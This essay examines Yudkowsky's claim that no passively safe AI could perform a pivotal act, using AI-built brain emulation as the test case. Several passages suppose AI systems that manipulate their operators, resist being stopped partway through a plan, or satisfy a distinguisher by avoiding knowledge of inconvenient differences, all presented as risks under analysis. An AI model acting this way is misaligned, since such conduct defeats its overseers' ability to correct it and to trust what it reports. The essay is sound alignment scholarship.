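# The no-weak-pivotal-act argument applied to brain emulation

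## What are brain emulation and a pivotal act, and why were they joined?

Whole brain emulation means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working model of it on a computer, which nobody has yet done. In AI safety, a pivotal act is an action that decisively improves humanity's prospects, above all by ending the danger that someone builds a catastrophic AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), joined the two ideas. If an AI could bring emulation about decades early, human minds running on computers could take over the hard work of making AI safe. Yudkowsky has also argued that no AI weak enough to be harmless could perform a pivotal act. Emulation is a fair test of that argument because it looks at first like a large but ordinary piece of laboratory science.

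### Scanning, translating, running

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), who surveyed the field, describe the aim of brain emulation as a model that reproduces the causal workings inside a brain, at whatever level of biological detail the builders choose. Outward resemblance is not enough. A chatbot that imitated someone's letters well enough to fool their friends would not be an emulation, because nothing in it corresponds to that person's neurons.

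*Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), an online study guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, divides brain emulation into three steps: scanning, translation and simulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a sceptical memo on the subject, gives the human brain about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, the contacts through which one neuron affects another. Scanning must tell these synapses apart, which takes a resolution of roughly 15 nanometres. Current methods reach it by fixing the brain chemically, cutting it up and imaging the pieces, so emulating a person this way would destroy the original brain. Scanning produces a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them. At about 100 bits per synapse, a human connectome would take up about two petabytes.

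Translation turns a static connectome into a model of how the neural tissue behaves. This requires a structure-to-function map, the rule for deriving that behaviour from a scan. Part of the rule describes how a neuron responds to its inputs over milliseconds, using well-established equations. Another part describes how synapses change over hours and days as the brain learns, and the memo identifies this as the critical uncertainty. Without the second part, an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but would never form a memory, so it could not work as a researcher. Neuroscientists have had the complete connectome of the tiny worm *C. elegans* for nearly four decades and still have no faithful emulation of it.

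The last stage, simulation, means running the model on sufficiently powerful computers. Zanichelli and colleagues add embodiment, since a brain needs a real or virtual body to exchange signals with. They also count recording brain activity as a core capability. Modellers can check a translation against recordings from living brains.

An upload is a person's mind running as an emulation. The economist Robin Hanson, writing in the futurist magazine Extropy (1994), compared making one to moving old software onto a new machine. A programmer can port a program without understanding what it does, as long as she understands the programming language. Hanson thought people with good enough models of single cells and synapses could likewise run a brain without understanding its larger organisation. For anyone in a hurry, a good part of emulation's appeal is that it could produce human-level intelligence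 without a theory of intelligence.

Uploads could also do two things that no person can. An operator could copy one, and the copy would need no childhood and no training: at the moment of copying there would be two identical minds, both ready for work, which would then drift apart as their experiences differed. And an upload on fast enough hardware would think faster than any biological brain. (Copies might also come out worse than their originals, humanlike in some tasks and alien in other respects, and making a simulation accurate enough to be sane is a problem in its own right.)

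Researchers are not close to doing any of this for humans. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, they have basic models that cover nearly all the neurons of the worm and of the fruit fly, which has about 140,000. Maximilian Schons, who worked on the 2025 survey, writes in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that the first human emulation will likely come within the next few decades. Yudkowsky's proposal concerns how an AI could change that schedule.

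### General, narrow and task-bound AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can reason across all the fields in which people can. Narrow AI handles one kind of problem and has little ability outside it. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger of MIRI gives the example of AlphaGo, a Go program that reasons impressively about sequences of board positions but cannot reason about the physical world. An AI of either kind is misaligned if it pursues goals other than the ones its makers intended. Misalignment is a nuisance in a weak system, and the fear is that it will occur in a system that can out-think the people trying to correct it.

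Yudkowsky's hopes for emulation rested on a task AGI, something between a narrow tool and an all-powerful machine. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines it as a general AI that follows human orders of limited scope, each of which it can complete with a bounded amount of effort and resources. A "sovereign", by contrast, is an AI that pursues long-term goals in the world on its own judgement. A task AGI might be easier to build safely than a sovereign, though the entry estimates that this could bring the problem down only from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

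### A term with a guard on it

Yudkowsky set out the idea of a pivotal act on Arbital, an online encyclopedia he helped to found. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines such acts as actions "that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The time scale makes sense if one believes, as he does, that the arrival of AI far beyond human ability will settle everything that happens afterwards. The negative counterpart is an existential catastrophe. The word "pivotal" once covered both, but by late 2021 researchers had narrowed it to positive acts because they kept finding that they had no clear term for them alone.

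Yudkowsky calls the term "guarded", meaning that he expects people to stretch it and wants to stop them. He imagines a researcher who takes a grant for AI safety and writes about robotic cars and unemployed truckers, because they can be sure of finishing such a paper. If challenged on its relevance, the researcher can always argue that unemployment might slow economic growth, that slower growth might make countries more hostile to one another, and that hostile countries would find it harder to prevent an AI arms race. Even if every step is true, the paper would be only one small influence among very many, and its publication would leave the world in as much danger as before.

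He illustrates the distinction with a card game. Superintelligences are the aces in a deck, red for good and black for fatal, and humanity keeps dealing until an ace turns up. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal. A card that only moved the share of red aces from 50% to 51% would be well worth having, but he would not call it pivotal. Curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis would not be pivotal either.

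This definition is hard to apply between 51% and 90%, where Yudkowsky gives no rule. He admits that he is reasoning qualitatively because nobody can put solid numbers on such effects. Whether emulation qualifies therefore depends on how much one thinks it would shift the odds, and people who agree about all the neuroscience could still disagree about that. The guard against loose use of the term also seems not to have worked very well, judging by a LessWrong forum post titled *Pivotal acts means something specific*.

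### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed

Yudkowsky's own emulation example begins with a "behaviorist genie", a task AGI whose builders forbid it to model human minds in great detail. They do so because an AI with a good model of its operators could manipulate them, and because a detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be conscious. The genie understands the material world extremely well, and it can build and deploy molecular nanotechnology, machinery that works at the scale of single molecules. The operators tell it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little error as possible. Yudkowsky stipulates that it can do this without simulating whole human brains as test cases, but he does not explain how. The operators then use the device to upload, say, fifty human researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed.

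In one calendar year, the team does 50 × 10,000 = 500,000 researcher-years of work. Each member experiences 100 years in 100 ÷ 10,000 = 0.01 calendar years, or about 3.65 days.

The century of thinking time matters more than the total of 500,000 researcher-years. A sufficiently rich government could in principle get the same total by hiring half a million people for a year, but each of them would have only that year to think, and extra staff help little with a problem in which each step depends on the one before. The uploads would have decades or centuries to work through those steps in sequence, without hurry.

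Yudkowsky is explicit that uploading the researchers would neither save the world nor destroy it, since they would still have to solve the alignment problem, getting a powerful AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, and might fail. He calls the act pivotal because of how it changes their chances. Instead of having to hurry in an equal-speed race against everyone else building AI, the same fifty people would have practically unlimited time to check their work, and the best strategy for everyone concerned would be drastically different from what it was the week before. In the card game, the deal would continue with a much redder deck. The example also escapes the objection to the paper on truckers, because there would be no uploads at all without the AI, so these would not be a few more drops in a pool.

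How much a century of thought would help depends on what kind of work alignment turns out to require. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that the rest of the world, including computers, would seem slow to a fast upload. To a researcher running at 10,000 times normal speed, a computation that takes a day on an outside machine would seem to take more than 27 years. The speedup would help enormously with problems that need only thought, but far less with problems that need experiments on large neural networks, which make up a good deal of alignment research today.

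The speed is also an assumption. The 2026 memo predicts that emulations will run at no more than about five times real time, and that each will need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a powerful AI chip. Fifty uploads at that speed would do 250 researcher-years of work per calendar year, and a century of thought would take them twenty years. The example could still hold, because an AI with molecular nanotechnology could presumably build much better computers. But a lesser AI that solved the scanning and the translation and left people to run the emulations on ordinary chips would give them a far smaller advantage.

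### An alternative to melting the GPUs

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect AGI to end in disaster. His example of a pivotal act was burning all GPUs, the chips companies use to train AI. Later that month, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch objected to any single group planning such an act. He argued that the plan would frighten rival laboratories into racing harder, and that a change of that size would be safer if many institutions and states each carried out part of it. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had chosen the GPU example to be frank about how frightening pivotal acts are.

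Bensinger replied under the same post with a pivotal act he liked other than "melt all GPUs". He suggested using AGI to build fast, high-fidelity emulations, then running thousands of very fast copies of your best thinkers. That might make it realistic to monitor AGI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened, without mass destruction of property. He thought such acts were worth looking for partly because they would do less damage, but more importantly because an AI that could carry them out might be less difficult to align.

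Bensinger's thousands of uploads would watch other people's projects and stop some of them, whereas Yudkowsky's fifty were only to think until they had solved alignment. Bensinger's uploads would therefore have to act in the outside world and have the power to overrule whoever runs the projects. His plan is gentler than melting every GPU on Earth, but it still requires a small group to police everyone else.

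Within a year Bensinger was also using emulation as a warning. His 2023 essay for MIRI gives inventing fast emulation as its recurring example of a goal so ambitious that most plans for reaching it would kill everybody. This is compatible with his earlier comment, which assumed that the AGI's makers had managed to align it. Others have considered pursuing emulation without AGI. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* is a forum dialogue about a plan for human uploads, in which one participant sees labelling proteins in the membranes of neurons as the main obstacle.

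Both of the original proposals, though, give the job to a very capable machine. An AI that can invent molecular nanotechnology to order would be catastrophic if its goals were wrong, so its makers would have to solve a large part of the alignment problem before they could upload anyone to work on the rest. They could skip that step if whole brain emulation could be brought about by a passively safe AI, one that lacks the ability to do great harm whatever its goals.

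## Why would no weak AI be able to perform a pivotal act?

Yudkowsky thinks that no passively safe AI could bring about emulation, or do anything else that would change the world's prospects as much. He gave his reasons in *AGI Ruin* (2022), the same list in which he offered burning all GPUs as an example. He describes the list as poorly organized, and the argument about weak AI runs through six of its numbered items. Put in order, it goes roughly like this:

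1. Soon after one project can build an AI capable of destroying the world, others can too. Yudkowsky guesses at five more within two years.
2. A project that keeps its own AI weak does not stop the others. Somebody therefore has to perform a pivotal act while few projects have the technology.
3. People cannot perform one unaided, because the rivals they would have to stop are about as capable as they are. They need an AI that can do things they could not work out for themselves.
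4. Any AI capable enough for that is capable enough to do enormous harm.
5. So the AI that performs the act has to be safe because of how people built it, and not because it is weak.

He compares such an AI to a nuclear reactor core, which melts down unless somebody actively maintains the features that keep it stable.

Many people deny that anybody has to perform a pivotal act. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch quotes the passage on weak acts and objects to it. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, eight members of the team rated their agreement with each of Yudkowsky's arguments, and one of them thought most of the team doubted the need for such an act. If Yudkowsky is right about the need, the question is whether any AI capable of performing the act would also be capable of enormous harm.

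### Four conditions at once

Nobody can refute Yudkowsky just by describing an AI that is safe, or one that is useful. A single proposal has to meet four conditions together:

- The AI is passively safe.
- The act stops every other dangerous AI project, including the ones nobody has heard of yet.
- It works in time, which means within about a year.
- People cannot already do it without the AI.

At different points in the list, Yudkowsky mentions time limits of six months, one year, two years and three years. Bensinger, in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023), thinks that leaving the world unmonitored for one year after the invention of AGI already carries a lot of risk, and that three years is clearly too long.

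Most proposals meet some of the conditions and fail the others. Yudkowsky points out that a sponge is passively safe, but owning one will not stop Facebook's researchers from destroying the world six months later. An AI that posts scientifically literate arguments on Twitter will not stop them either.

Yudkowsky had discussed more serious candidates with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in online conversations in September 2021. Ngo suggested monitoring every AGI project closely enough for the United States and China to cooperate without either fearing that the other was cheating. Yudkowsky doubted that governments would ever agree to enough monitoring, and asked why, if they would, they could not start now, since the plan barely relied on AI. Ngo also suggested using AI to produce arguments and demonstrations alarming enough to make world leaders slow AI down. Yudkowsky answered that this would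 take superhuman manipulation, about the worst ability to give an AI whose goals you are unsure of.

Yudkowsky conceded that somebody might well build an AI that was superhuman at proving theorems and harmed nobody. If aliens promised to hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, he would try to build a system that found the proof by memorising enormous numbers of shallow patterns. But he knew of no theorem whose proof would actually stop anyone from building a catastrophic AI.

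### The claim in symbols

Let *h* be what people can do unaided, *c(T)* the least capability that suffices for a task *T*, and *d* the danger threshold, above which a system is no longer passively safe. A weak pivotal act exists only if there is some pivotal task *T* for which

*h* < *c(T)* ≤ *d*.

Yudkowsky claims that no pivotal task *T* both requires an AI and can be done by a safe one. The time limit and the need to stop every project are part of what makes *T* pivotal.

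Yudkowsky thinks that no pivotal act lies between *h* and *d*, though many other tasks do. For example, AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, did something that biologists could not do, and it has no prospect of taking over the world.

Yudkowsky's most direct reason is that it takes a lot of power to prevent everybody else from building AGI. This is good support for *h* < *c(T)*, because if your rivals are about as capable as you are and do not want you to stop them, you will need something you do not yet have. It is much weaker support for *c(T)* > *d*, because a pivotal act might need only a little more than people can already do, or a great deal more of some harmless skill. To rule out both possibilities, Yudkowsky needs his further claims about how AI systems learn and think.

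### Why people have not already done it

Bensinger's essay sets the dangerous level at AI that can do science roughly as well as a productive human scientist. A commenter asked him why human scientists have not already performed a pivotal act.

Bensinger answered that the weakest AIs at that level could not perform a pivotal act either, and that he expects far stronger ones within a few years of the first. He added that people could probably build advanced nanotechnology by themselves, but too slowly. In an unpublished 2017 draft, he and a colleague gave what they described as rough, intuitive guesses of the odds that an organisation with $10 billion and the ability to attract top researchers would reach a decisive level of nanotechnology. They put the chance at 15% within ten years and 40% within 25. With $20 billion and 50 years, they put it at 85%.

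If he is right, *h* depends on how long people have. If *h(t)* is what they can do in *t* years, nanotechnology is far above *h*(1) but quite possibly below *h*(50). An AI could make up the difference by being fast, using only ideas that a good scientist could eventually have had. That is more encouraging than *AGI Ruin*, where people need a machine to do things they were never close to working out. Yudkowsky told Ngo that a pivotal act requires an AI noticeably better than a human at designing nanotechnology, and that if it didn't, he would be gathering the smartest people alive and doing it directly.

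Speed can be dangerous in itself, though. An AI that does fifty years of nanotechnology research in one year ends up with nanotechnology, so whether a fast but otherwise ordinary researcher could be passively safe depends on what it is researching.

### Profiles and the weakest sufficient system

The inequality treats capability as one number, which is a large simplification. Most of Yudkowsky's examples of dangerous AIs involve combinations of abilities that no single score would capture. One is an AI that can build a nanosystem and has permission to do so. Another can build a nanosystem, get onto the internet without permission, and pay a human to mix the ingredients. A third can break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself, and a fourth can manipulate people like machinery and has any channel for doing so.

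Suppose that only engineering and manipulation matter, each scored out of ten, and that an AI is dangerous only when both scores reach five. A system that scores nine for engineering and one for manipulation is harmless, while one that scores five for each is dangerous, although their averages are the same. If a pivotal task required only an engineering score of eight, the harmless system could do it. *Bounded AI might be viable* uses a similar two-capability diagram to illustrate a "Goldilocks Zone", a region of capability combinations that would deliver many of the benefits of superintelligence without the central risk of catastrophe.

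The claim therefore has to be stated with sets instead of numbers. Let *S(T)* be the set of capability profiles that suffice for task *T*, and *D* the set of dangerous profiles. Yudkowsky must hold that *S(T)* lies entirely inside *D* for every pivotal *T* beyond human reach. A single profile in *S(T)* but outside *D*, for any such *T*, would be a counterexample.

Nanotechnology is a poor place to look for a pivotal act that a weak AI could perform. According to Yudkowsky's list, an AI that can build nanosystems and is allowed to do so is dangerous because of its engineering ability alone, even if it is bad at manipulating people. A pivotal task in a less dangerous field would be more likely to be one a weak AI could do, and this is much of the appeal of emulation.

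It also matters which AI one imagines doing the task. In a later exchange, Ngo pointed out that a very intelligent AI with large goals of its own would probably do undesirable things if given almost any task, so its misbehaviour on task *X* is very little evidence about *X*. He wanted to know how agentic the *first* AI able to do *X* would be, meaning roughly how good it would be at taking over the world compared with its other skills. He drew an analogy with evolution. Humans took over the world without first solving the Riemann hypothesis, because human intelligence is general but better suited to building civilisations than to mathematics, whereas an AI might be better suited to mathematics.

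The first system able to do a task may not be the weakest one that could do it. A company that scales up a general model may end up with one far more capable than the task requires, and Yudkowsky's expectations are mostly about what such companies will happen to build. But a counterexample to the claim that no weak AI could perform a pivotal act needs only the weakest system that could perform one, provided that somebody can deliberately build it in time, so scenarios in which much stronger systems cause disaster don't count against it.

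### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky thinks an AI's capabilities can't be confined to the tasks people choose for it. His best-known argument is that nobody can build a system that drives red cars well but can't drive blue ones, because what it learns about driving red cars also applies to blue cars. He expects that, in general, the methods an AI uses to solve the problems people want solved will also readily solve problems they don't want solved.

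The analogy is rather loaded, since paint makes no difference to driving. The question is whether designing a nanosystem, or a brain scanner, is as close to manipulating people as driving a red car is to driving a blue one. Yudkowsky has better evidence than the cars. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, yet the same brains could build nuclear power plants. He remarked to Ngo that humans have a visual cortex but no car-design cortex. He also recalled that Hanson had expected AI to need separate training in many fields, and had not expected anything like GPT-3, a language model that picked up a wide range of skills from predicting text.

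Some examples also supported Ngo. People once thought of chess as the pinnacle of human reasoning, until an algorithm that was useless for almost everything else mastered it. Systems far less general than people had thought necessary also succeeded at Go, StarCraft and protein folding. Yudkowsky argued that anyone ignorant of how thinking works will imagine skills to be more separate than they are. Ngo replied that ignorance can also make people lump skills together. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that somebody who had never heard of the visual and auditory cortices would be too quick to assume that every mind must both see and hear.

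So skills only sometimes come in bundles, and the general principle will not settle a particular case. The two men came closest to settling one when Ngo asked what separates protein folding from designing nanotechnology. Yudkowsky thought the answer might matter a lot, because if the two problems were of the same kind, people could perhaps build nanotechnology with a successor to AlphaFold that was just as safe. He did not believe they were, because AlphaFold lacks the machinery to invent new concepts or use them. The red-car argument is therefore much more convincing for tasks that require invention than for tasks that don't.

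### Nobody gets a thousand tries

Yudkowsky's next reason is that an AI can't learn to perform a pivotal act by failing at it repeatedly. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, surpassed all human knowledge of the game in about a day. It could lose many games because each one cost almost nothing to play. Attempts at building nanotechnology are expensive, and nobody could try and fail a thousand times to burn all the GPUs, if only because people would notice.

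An AI therefore cannot learn a pivotal act by practising it. Its makers have to train it on a cheap, safe task, then rely on its abilities carrying over to the real one. But an AI whose abilities carry over that far can do things its makers have never seen it do, and they need its good behaviour to carry over just as far. Yudkowsky knows of no case in which people could train a safe level of ability in a safe, cheap setting and then use that ability to save the world.

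Ngo thought people would find clever ways around the shortage of training examples. If there were too few simulations to train on, they might train another narrow system to help produce more. Yudkowsky replied that there would not be enough examples to train the second system either.

That reply is good where nobody has any data, but less so where people can measure what they want to predict. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that experimenters had spent decades determining, not by trying and failing to make proteins. With such measurements, an AI can become superhuman at part of a pivotal project without attempting the whole project. The obstacle Yudkowsky describes applies to a whole act that has to work the first time, but it may not apply to every part of that act.

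How well skills learned in games and simulated environments transfer to messier tasks, such as booking flights, is an open question. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra suggests this question as a test that might separate her view of AI progress from that of the person she is debating. Poor transfer would make narrow systems easier to contain, but also less likely to perform a pivotal act.

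### Deep and shallow problem-solving

Both reasons rest on a view of what it takes to solve very hard problems. Yudkowsky distinguishes shallow problem-solving, which relies on memorising and recombining huge numbers of patterns, from a deeper kind. GPT-3 was his standard example of a shallow system. Deep problem-solving includes discarding the generalisations behind earlier answers, inventing new ways to represent a question, and working out which questions to ask, all in unfamiliar fields where practice takes too many resources. He thinks that inventing nanotechnology requires deep problem-solving. He asked Ngo why an AI that powerful would not also notice that the world contains humans, or notice itself.

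Depth is dangerous, on his account, because it involves searching for whatever leads to a particular outcome. In Bensinger's fuller version, someone working on a hard scientific problem has to ignore nearly all possible thoughts and concentrate on the few that bear on it. An AI that does this is being strategic about its own thinking, and he thinks it will be much harder to keep such an AI from being strategic about the outside world. He counts an AI as goal-directed if it steers towards outcomes, even if it isn't conscious, has no model of itself, and doesn't keep the same goal for long.

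Nate Soares of MIRI, who moderated the conversations with Ngo, argued that the danger lies in the plan itself, regardless of what produced it. A plan that reaches an unlikely goal despite obstacles must contain ways of correcting its course. If people decide halfway through that they want to stop it, those corrections would work against them as they would against any other obstacle.

Ngo tried several ways of separating the useful thinking from the dangerous kind. He imagined an AI that makes plans only for hypothetical situations and writes them down for people to read. Yudkowsky granted that this might be somewhat safer, but said that anyone could turn it back into the dangerous planner, without changing anything inside it, by giving it the actual world as its hypothetical situation. Ngo then asked whether training could get an AI to spend 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating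 the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system that designs nanotechnology and spends 1% of its time on how to kill its operators is lethal.

Ngo was on firmer ground when he turned to where human ambition comes from. Evolution optimised humans for surviving in harsh environments and competing with one another, and hardly at all for doing science. An AI trained mainly on scientific questions would have a different history, and might become superb at research while remaining poor at pursuing power. It might also lose track of what it was doing after a week, simply because nobody had trained it to remember for longer. (Yudkowsky was not reassured by this last idea. As he recalled it, one language model trained on stretches of about 380 tokens, or fragments of text, had gone on to cope with about 4,000.)

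Ngo also doubted that there was a sharp line between shallow and deep. He saw a continuous range, on which a system that memorises more and more patterns has to start understanding them at a higher level of abstraction. He also pressed Yudkowsky on where shallow methods would reach their limits. If narrow AI could beat a person of low intelligence at research but never match a good scientist, its limits would have to fall between the two, a gap that Yudkowsky usually regards as tiny. Yudkowsky guessed that the limits lay below even the less intelligent person. He was speaking in 2021 about machines that did not yet exist, though some of them now do.

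Yudkowsky was less dogmatic about this than the list makes him sound. He could imagine an AI becoming a skilful scientist by thinking 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour, though this would greatly surprise him. Ngo wrote after their first conversations that he had found the arguments about goal-direction less convincing than he had expected. In a later conversation, he said that going through the steps of inventing nanotechnology made Yudkowsky's position more compelling.

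The written case is probably weakest in its step from doing hard science to pursuing goals. Bensinger says he knows of no good source that fully sets out why AIs able to do science would pursue goals by default, and one reader replied that this step was still missing. Evolution produced scientists who also have goals, but that is only one example, and evolution rewarded the pursuit of goals long before anybody did science. The example could make someone worry about a general AI scientist, but it cannot show that every system sufficient for a pivotal act would be one.

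### Nobody has named one

Another kind of evidence for Yudkowsky's view is that people have looked for a weak pivotal act and nobody has found one. Bensinger concludes from this that there very likely is none.

The better a search for a weak pivotal act was, the more its failure should lower your confidence that one exists. Suppose you begin with 30% confidence, and you think the searchers had probability *q* of finding such an act if it existed. After they fail, your confidence should be 0.3(1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − 0.3*q*). That is about 18% if *q* is 50%, and about 4% if *q* is 90%.

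Outsiders will find it hard to justify a high *q* because they cannot inspect the full list of candidate acts or see why each one failed. Bensinger acknowledges that MIRI has not published a detailed account of pivotal acts. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had a better act in mind than melting all GPUs, but did not name it because it too was far outside what is politically acceptable.

Counting rejected proposals also risks counting the same evidence twice. When Yudkowsky rejects a proposal because the AI would need deep problem-solving, the rejection depends on his view of deep problem-solving, and even a hundred such rejections add no support for that view. The informative failures are those in which the AI might be safe but the act is too small. Examples include the theorem-prover and an AI that only analyses data from a particle collider it neither built nor ran. Yudkowsky accepted that the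 collider AI would be less dangerous, but observed that nobody could save the world with it. Such cases suggest that abilities are seldom both harmless and decisive, but they do not support his stronger claim that weak pivotal acts do not exist.

### Safety by other means

Yudkowsky thinks people could, in principle, make a strong AI safe. If we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that work in practice, he thinks we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But nobody has that textbook, and people will not get unlimited retries at a task where one bad failure kills everyone. He also does not require perfect safety, and would accept a powerful AGI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

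He makes the same allowance for narrow systems. He and Ngo discussed an AI that would design nanotechnology the way a beaver builds dams, with specialised abilities and no general capacity to learn. When asked whether people could build an AI that was good only at this and not at manipulating humans, he answered, "Perhaps, but not by default". He did not know how to do it and did not expect it to be the easiest way to get an AI that could design nanotechnology.

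Yudkowsky's claim is about the set *B* of systems that people can build with roughly their current methods before somebody else builds a catastrophic one. He believes that every system in *B* that can perform a pivotal act beyond human reach is also in *D*, the set of dangerous systems. Someone could prove him wrong by finding a safe system already in *B* that can perform such an act. Someone could also invent a method of building one, which would enlarge *B* and could make a weak pivotal act possible even if he had been right about every system people previously knew how to build.

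## Would one AI able to deliver emulation be safe?

The simplest way to get emulation would be to ask one AI for working uploads and leave the whole task to it. According to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, a short online explainer, researchers still lack a good enough scanner, the neuroscience to interpret its scans and perhaps the computing power to run the emulation.

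The AI would therefore have to invent the scanner, do original neuroscience to find out how the brain's structure determines its function, and design computers fast enough to make the uploads worth having. It would also have to judge whether each simulation was a good enough copy of the person, unless people could judge that themselves.

Using one AI for every step would have the practical advantage of making faults easier to trace. If an upload came out confused, the fault could lie in the scan, the map or the chips, and finding it would require understanding all three. But an AI that understands all three has much broader capabilities than AlphaFold, which makes it harder to believe that it is harmless.

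### What counts as a good enough copy

Yudkowsky thought the hardest problem was judging the copies. In *Faithful simulation* (2016), he asked how anyone could instruct a task AGI to upload a person without the result being "crazy or psychotic".

A perfect copy is impossible. The brain is almost certainly a chaotic system, in which tiny differences grow very fast. If a difference doubled every tenth of a second, it would be about a trillion times larger after four seconds. No scan is exact, so an upload and its original would soon think different thoughts even in identical surroundings. Two identical biological brains would also diverge, so divergence is not a defect in itself, and the important question is which differences are acceptable.

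Yudkowsky defines an acceptable simulation by what people want it for. Let *D* be a physical process that would eventually produce trustworthy and very valuable information, such as a researcher thinking for a century. Let *S* be a simulation of *D* that runs faster. *S* is "adequate" if

|E[*V*(*S*)] − E[*V*(*D*)]| ≤ ε,

where *V* is the value people get from using the process, E is the expected value, and ε is a small tolerance.

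*V* depends on human values. Telling the AI to preserve whatever the brain computes wouldn't remove this dependence, because a brain computes many things nobody cares about, such as whether the total number of synapse activations is odd or even. People would care very much if the AI's model of serotonin, a chemical that affects mood, were slightly wrong and the error turned the person into a psychopath. Yet nothing in the physics marks the serotonin error as worse than an error in the odd-or-even count. If the plan is to have a few fast uploads work on the alignment problem, the serotonin error would leave that work to psychopaths.

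He hoped to avoid this problem by asking for a "faithful" simulation, which is a stricter but simpler standard. It would rule out the serotonin error along with many harmless errors, so the AI would not need to know which ones were harmful. The standard would still have to be loose enough for the simulation to ignore individual quarks and run at a useful speed.

### Millions of people for ten seconds each

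An engineer would normally build some uploads, see how they behave and adjust the method. An AI working this way might watch millions of hypothetical brains for ten seconds each. Yudkowsky objects that this could amount to creating millions of people and then killing them.

Bostrom uses the word "mindcrime" for moral harm that takes place inside an AI's own thinking. A model can raise this problem without being an exact copy of anyone. According to Arbital's *Mindcrime*, a model that treated some parts of a mind abstractly might still compute the rest in enough detail to be conscious. Yudkowsky adds in *Nonperson Predicates* that an AI looking for the most accurate way to predict people may well arrive at a model that is itself a person.

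Giving up whole-brain tests would mean losing very good evidence. Suppose the AI's method had a fault that gave each upload an independent 80% chance of schizophrenia. If people uploaded just three volunteers, the chance that none of them developed it would be 0.2³, or 0.8%. If a fault affected only one upload in a hundred, it would take about 300 volunteers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. So a handful of consenting volunteers could expose the worst faults without the AI running and discarding millions of minds. The volunteers would be taking a terrible risk, especially if the scan destroyed the original brain.

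### Two columns at a time

Yudkowsky preferred to have the AI test its models of small pieces of the brain, starting with single neurons and synapses and working up to about two interacting cortical columns (narrow cylinders of tissue running through the brain's outer layer). If these models were faithful, people could be confident that a whole brain made of them would be faithful too, without the AI ever having to simulate a whole brain or even think about one.

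He also saw how this could fail. Suppose the simulation disturbs each neuron by a single phonon, the smallest unit of vibration in a material. Ordinary heat disturbs neurons more than that, so every neuron would pass the test. But if all the disturbances pushed some larger property of the brain in the same direction, the combined effect might be very significant.

The direction of the errors matters because random errors mostly cancel. Suppose a million simulated synapses each release an amount of serotonin that is wrong by 1%. If the errors are in random directions, the average is typically off by 1% ÷ √1,000,000, or 0.001%. If every synapse releases too much, the average is off by 1%. Testing one synapse at a time would show a 1% error in both cases.

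A better test would pool its measurements. If healthy synapses vary by 30%, averaging 10,000 of them reduces the uncertainty to 0.3%, which is enough to reveal a shared error of 1%. Systematic errors are therefore manageable in any quantity that somebody has thought to measure, but much more worrying in quantities that nobody has thought of, or in effects that only appear in pieces of brain larger than two columns. For example, the neurons that supply serotonin to the cortex have their cell bodies in the brainstem, so a test on two columns would leave out the cells that are most important to check.

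Rare events also show up poorly in local tests. In another exchange on Arbital, about an AI that predicts its operators' instructions, Yudkowsky imagined something important that a person would say in at least one round out of a hundred. The best guess for any single round is that the person won't say it, so an AI that always makes the best guess never predicts it. Its absence from all hundred rounds is catastrophic.

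Yudkowsky makes a more general version of the point in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, where he doubts that a large system built from small aligned agents must itself be aligned. He compares it to the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which the parts of a system follow rules without understanding Chinese, though the whole might understand it. A property of the parts carries over to the whole only given further assumptions. A good assumption for brains is that a brain consists of its cells and their surroundings interacting, so a simulation that got every local interaction exactly right would also get the whole brain right. The local test is unreliable only because its models are approximate, and nobody knows how accurate they must be to produce a sane mind.

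### Setting a second AI to spot the difference

In a comment on the entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested a different standard, under which a simulation is adequate if it is hard to tell from the real system by comparing their inputs and outputs. Ideally, one AI, the modeller, would build the simulation, and an equally competent one, the distinguisher, would try to tell it from the original. The modeller would keep improving the simulation until it could fool the distinguisher. Researchers were already training image generators this way, using generative adversarial networks.

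The distinguisher handles chaos because it tests whether the upload's behaviour is of a kind the original might have produced, not whether the two had the same thought at the same moment. It would also detect psychopathy without anyone defining psychopathy in advance, provided it could learn to detect the differences that matter. Christiano guessed that he himself would call this probably easy for a powerful AI when the difference was really important, and that Yudkowsky would call it "way too hard to count on".

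Yudkowsky was more encouraging. He called the approach promising and thought the problem might "have a tractable core". He thought it very possible that the whole simulated human would be faithful if a reasonably smart observer could find no expected differences in the behaviour of neural columns. Then he listed three ways it might go wrong.

His first worry was that the AI might satisfy a demand for "no differences you know about" by avoiding knowledge of inconvenient differences. His second was that a limited AI, forbidden to compare thousands of simulated people with thousands of brains in vats, would test only columns and miss small differences that added up to an 80% probability of schizophrenia. About 40 people in a team of fifty uploads would then have schizophrenia.

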